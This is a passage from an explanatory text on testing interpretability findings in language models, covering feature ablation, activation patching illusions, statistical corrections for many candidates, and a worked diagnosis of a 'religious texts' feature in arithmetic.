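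Researchers can also choose control features that are active about as often as the features being tested. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used such controls for 26 features linked to a model correcting itself. Removing those 26 features lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing matched sets of 26 random features raised it to 4.2%, which was within the margin of error.

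The third test is to patch in the feature's activation from a prompt that differs only in a number, such as "36+51=". If this shifts the answer from 95 towards 87, the feature carries some information about the second number. Paired prompts rule out every feature that is equally active on both, but many features remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example in Gemma-2-2B whose activation differed between the two prompts.

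The researcher should increase the feature's activation as well as reduce it. If the feature promotes "95", a small increase should raise the logit for "95" and a small decrease should lower it. If both changes lower it, the model may be working poorly because its internal state is unusual. Both changes should keep the activation within the range it has on other sums.

The researcher should next try new numbers and wordings, such as "59+36=" and "What is 36 plus 59?" A feature that does arithmetic should have an orderly effect across many sums. For decimals, the new questions should include pairs like 9.1 and 9.25, where the longer number is larger. The researcher should also test the feature on scripture, because a learned association should improve predictions there.

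The last test uses a second dictionary, trained on the same layer from a different random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a method for doing this in an image model. The method pairs each feature with one in the second dictionary, ablates both, and measures the difference between the two effects relative to the size of the first. It can also combine up to eight features from the second dictionary to reproduce the first feature's contribution. If that takes several features, the original may be one of many ways to divide up the same activity.

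Training the model itself a second time would be a good test for interference, since accidental overlaps should differ between runs. But training a large model twice is expensive, so the test is mostly practical for small models.

### How high can a random score be?

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with a sum, and that each gets an independent random score from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some of the scores will still be high:

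| Score above | Expected number of neurons |
|---|---|
| 3 | 619 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.13 |

The highest score would be about 4.7 on average, or nearly 4.9 if the ranking ignores signs. A score above 4 would be strong evidence for a neuron the researcher had chosen in advance, because the chance of getting one at random is about 1 in 32,000. It is weak evidence for a neuron at the top of this list, because about 15 neurons would score that high by luck. Using paired prompts to cut the list to 10,700 candidates would lower the expected highest score only to about 3.9.

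Real scores aren't independent. If the neurons formed groups of 100 with identical scores, there would be only about 4,600 separate scores, and the highest would be about 3.7. But all 100 neurons in the top group would appear on the list together. If they had similar labels, a researcher might mistake a single chance result for 100 independent pieces of evidence.

Real scores may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme values are more common. Each score is a gradient multiplied by an activation, and products tend to have heavy tails. If the gradient and activation were independent and each followed a standard normal distribution, the highest of 458,752 scores would be more than 11 standard deviations above zero.

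"Noise" can be a misleading word here, because a score on one prompt has no sampling error and repeating the calculation gives the same result. A feature's direction can line up with the rest of the model by chance, but the effect of that alignment is real, so exact ablation on the same prompt would confirm it. Matched controls on that prompt wouldn't help much either, because the researcher picked the feature for its high score, and it will score higher than most random controls whatever the reason. Both tests are more convincing on sums that weren't used to choose the feature.

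Statistical corrections can also account for searching through many candidates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of candidates. With 458,752 neurons and an error rate of 5%, a neuron would need a score about 5.3 standard deviations from zero to count as significant. This threshold assumes normal tails, so it would be too low for scores that are products.

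*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to limit the share of false positives among the features it selects. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with each other but have no link of their own to the outcome. If the copies often do as well as the originals, the selection is letting in too many false positives. The method selected 129 features with a target of at most 10% false positives, or about 13. It only tests whether features are associated with labelled data, so a selected feature might still have no effect on the model's answer.

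In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. A standard analysis found "activity" related to emotion because it didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across 300 film reviews, parts of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations.

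Other false findings are harder to remove. A classifier trained on the random model's activity also predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance, because even random layers pass on some information about the words. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network. For "religious texts", this would mean training a dictionary on a randomised model and checking whether features with equally convincing labels appear near the top for "95".

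### How many questions are enough?

Even a test on new questions has some random error. If a model answers 1,280 independent questions and gets 55% right, the standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,280) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The true accuracy would probably be within about 2.7 points of 55%.

The 1,280 decimal comparisons in the Monitor test weren't independent, though. They consisted of 320 pairs of numbers, each in two orders and two question templates. If the model always got all four versions of a pair right or all four wrong, the test would effectively have 320 questions, and the standard error would be 2.8 points. More generally, when questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is larger by a factor of

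√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 2.2 points. In the most extreme case, only the digits after the decimal point would matter. There are just 16 combinations of those, so the standard error would be about 12 points.

The rise from 55% to 76% after zeroing the Bible neurons is far too large to be chance if the standard error is 1.4 or 2.8 points. The rise would be doubtful only in something like the extreme case. The comparison also used the same questions before and after, which usually reduces the error, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out. For example, if zeroing the neurons corrected 300 answers and made 30 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the improvement would be 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for separate sets of independent questions.

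### How interventions mislead

Setting a feature to zero can give it a value that it never has on sums. Setting it to its average over sums avoids this, although the combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

The effect of an ablation can also be smaller than the feature's direct contribution because other parts of the model compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a known problem, which researchers call the hydra effect. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "95", but when a researcher removes it, a later layer adds 1.7 more than usual. The logit then falls by only 0.3. If the researcher holds the later layers' outputs at their original values, the logit will fall by 2, the feature's direct contribution.

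The effect of removing a feature may also depend on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features in Gemma-3-1B and used the logit lens to check how the token's rank changed at the same layer. The rank stayed within about twice its original value for 91% of features from one dictionary and 68% from another. They report 96 to 98% for a third type of dictionary. They describe this as a comparison on the same base model, but the third type was for Llama and DeepSeek models, not Gemma, so the higher rates may be due to the models.

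Patching can even create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input of x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so that path is dormant.

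Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two runs and adds part of it to h₂. The units become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher seems to have found where the network stores its input, but the output normally depends on neither h₁ nor h₂.

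Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a likely case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP so that patching along it would make the model favour "John". Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, even though patching the entire MLP slightly increased that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same check, so patching doesn't always mislead.

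In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check would also reject h₃, the unit that really carries the input. By their calculation, dropping the disconnected part of h₃'s direction changes the patched output from 5 to 1.8, because the remaining direction is shorter. Rescaling it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the illusory direction. The check therefore can't distinguish h₃ from the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in this network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

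Wu and colleagues find that evidence weak because the 46.7% shift changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since three such components together could change the answer. The two groups also disagree about whether to call the effect an illusion or a discovery about the network. A path that becomes active only during patching doesn't help explain why a model wrote 95.

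Copying the model's whole vector at the same place gives a useful reference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if researchers split the vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. If copying the whole vector from "36+51=" changes the gap between the logits of "87" and "95" by 10, and copying only the part along one direction changes it by 14, the rest must change it by about −4. The larger effect doesn't mean the direction represents the number more cleanly.

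In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the model's judgment of a film review moved the output three times as far as the whole vector did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from maximizing the effect to matching that of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Dictionary training doesn't usually reward large effects on the output, so the problem should be milder for dictionary features. But a researcher who takes features from the top of an attribution list is also selecting for large effects.

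### Supposed reasoning features

Changing the text can show whether a feature's label is right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this method. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" as those that were more active on written reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features responded to words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore".

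One study examined six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For most combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each feature into 500 ordinary passages, for example by putting three words at the start or spreading them through the text.

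In the main experiments, 45 to 90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, using the best result for each feature from eight ways of inserting the words. Choosing the best of eight favours high results, but it can't explain these, because with 500 passages in each condition, random variation would produce a rise of 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts.

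For features that didn't respond to inserted words, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature detected and try to prove the reasoning label wrong. It wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

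One feature was active on a passage that worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of 7. It was inactive on a plainer version of the same subtraction but active on a passage about someone who "thoroughly" inspected storage tanks. The feature seems to respond to first-person accounts of careful steps, whether or not they involve reasoning.

The result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks. A feature could respond to certain words and still contribute to reasoning, and a determined search can probably find a few counterexamples for almost any label. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-supported role, such as Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9, would show whether a genuine feature can pass.

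The study's small steering test also shows why strong interventions are hard to interpret. The researchers added twice a feature's maximum activation to the model and reported minimal changes or drops in accuracy. For one feature, accuracy on hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, but an intervention that strong might damage the model's answers whatever the feature represents.

To test a feature labeled "religious texts", a researcher could write prayers without numbers and shopping lists full of pairs like "9:11". If the feature is active on the lists but not on the prayers, it probably responds to a way of writing numbers, and the label is wrong.

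### Diagnosing "religious texts"

Suppose the "religious texts" feature has an activation of 3 on the "=" sign of "36+59=" and a score of 1.5 for the logit of "95". Removing the feature lowers the logit by 1.2, so the score was roughly right. Similar features active on the same "=" sign have much smaller effects. The feature's activation is also 3 on "36+51=", so patching in that value changes nothing. Setting the activation to 2 lowers the logit of "95" by 0.4, and setting it to 4 raises the logit by 0.4.

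The feature therefore promotes "95" without helping the model tell 59 from 51. The researcher tries 400 new sums and finds that the feature promotes numbers in the nineties whatever the right answer is. Removing the feature leaves accuracy about the same. These results make it unlikely that the feature does useful arithmetic, but they fit both interference and a learned association.

Text from the Bible can help decide between the explanations. Only Psalms has chapters numbered in the nineties, so a model could have learned to predict such numbers in religious text. If removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting psalm numbers, a learned association is the better explanation. If removing it makes no difference to those predictions or to predictions on any other text, interference is more likely.

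The table gives this result and some others the researcher might have found.

| Test result | Best explanation | What else is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature does almost nothing, even together with similar features | Scoring error | Dictionary artefact, if the score came from an attribution graph |
| Removing matched features has just as large an effect | None of the five in particular | The model may be sensitive to any change of that size |
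| Removing it lowers the logits of all numbers equally | Learned association or incomplete label | The feature may help produce numbers in general, without favouring 95 |
| On many sums, removing it spoils the last digit but not the rough size | Incomplete label | Dictionary artefact, if a second dictionary has no match |
| It promotes the nineties on every sum and improves predictions of psalm numbers | Learned association | The dictionary may have merged two directions |
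| It promotes the nineties on every sum and improves predictions nowhere | Interference | The feature may be useful on text that nobody tested |
| It improves predictions of psalm numbers, but promotes unrelated numbers on sums | Learned association on scripture, interference on sums | A second role that the label misses |
| A second dictionary needs several features to reproduce its effect | Dictionary artefact | The activity may still do arithmetic, or carry a learned association |

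Some of these results fit two explanations. If removing the feature makes the model get the last digit wrong, but a second dictionary has no matching feature, the model may represent last digits on a circle that the two dictionaries divide differently. The researcher could test this by moving the model's activity around the circle directly, without using either dictionary's features. If the last digit changes as expected, the model does use the circle for arithmetic, even though "religious texts" isn't a separate unit in the model.
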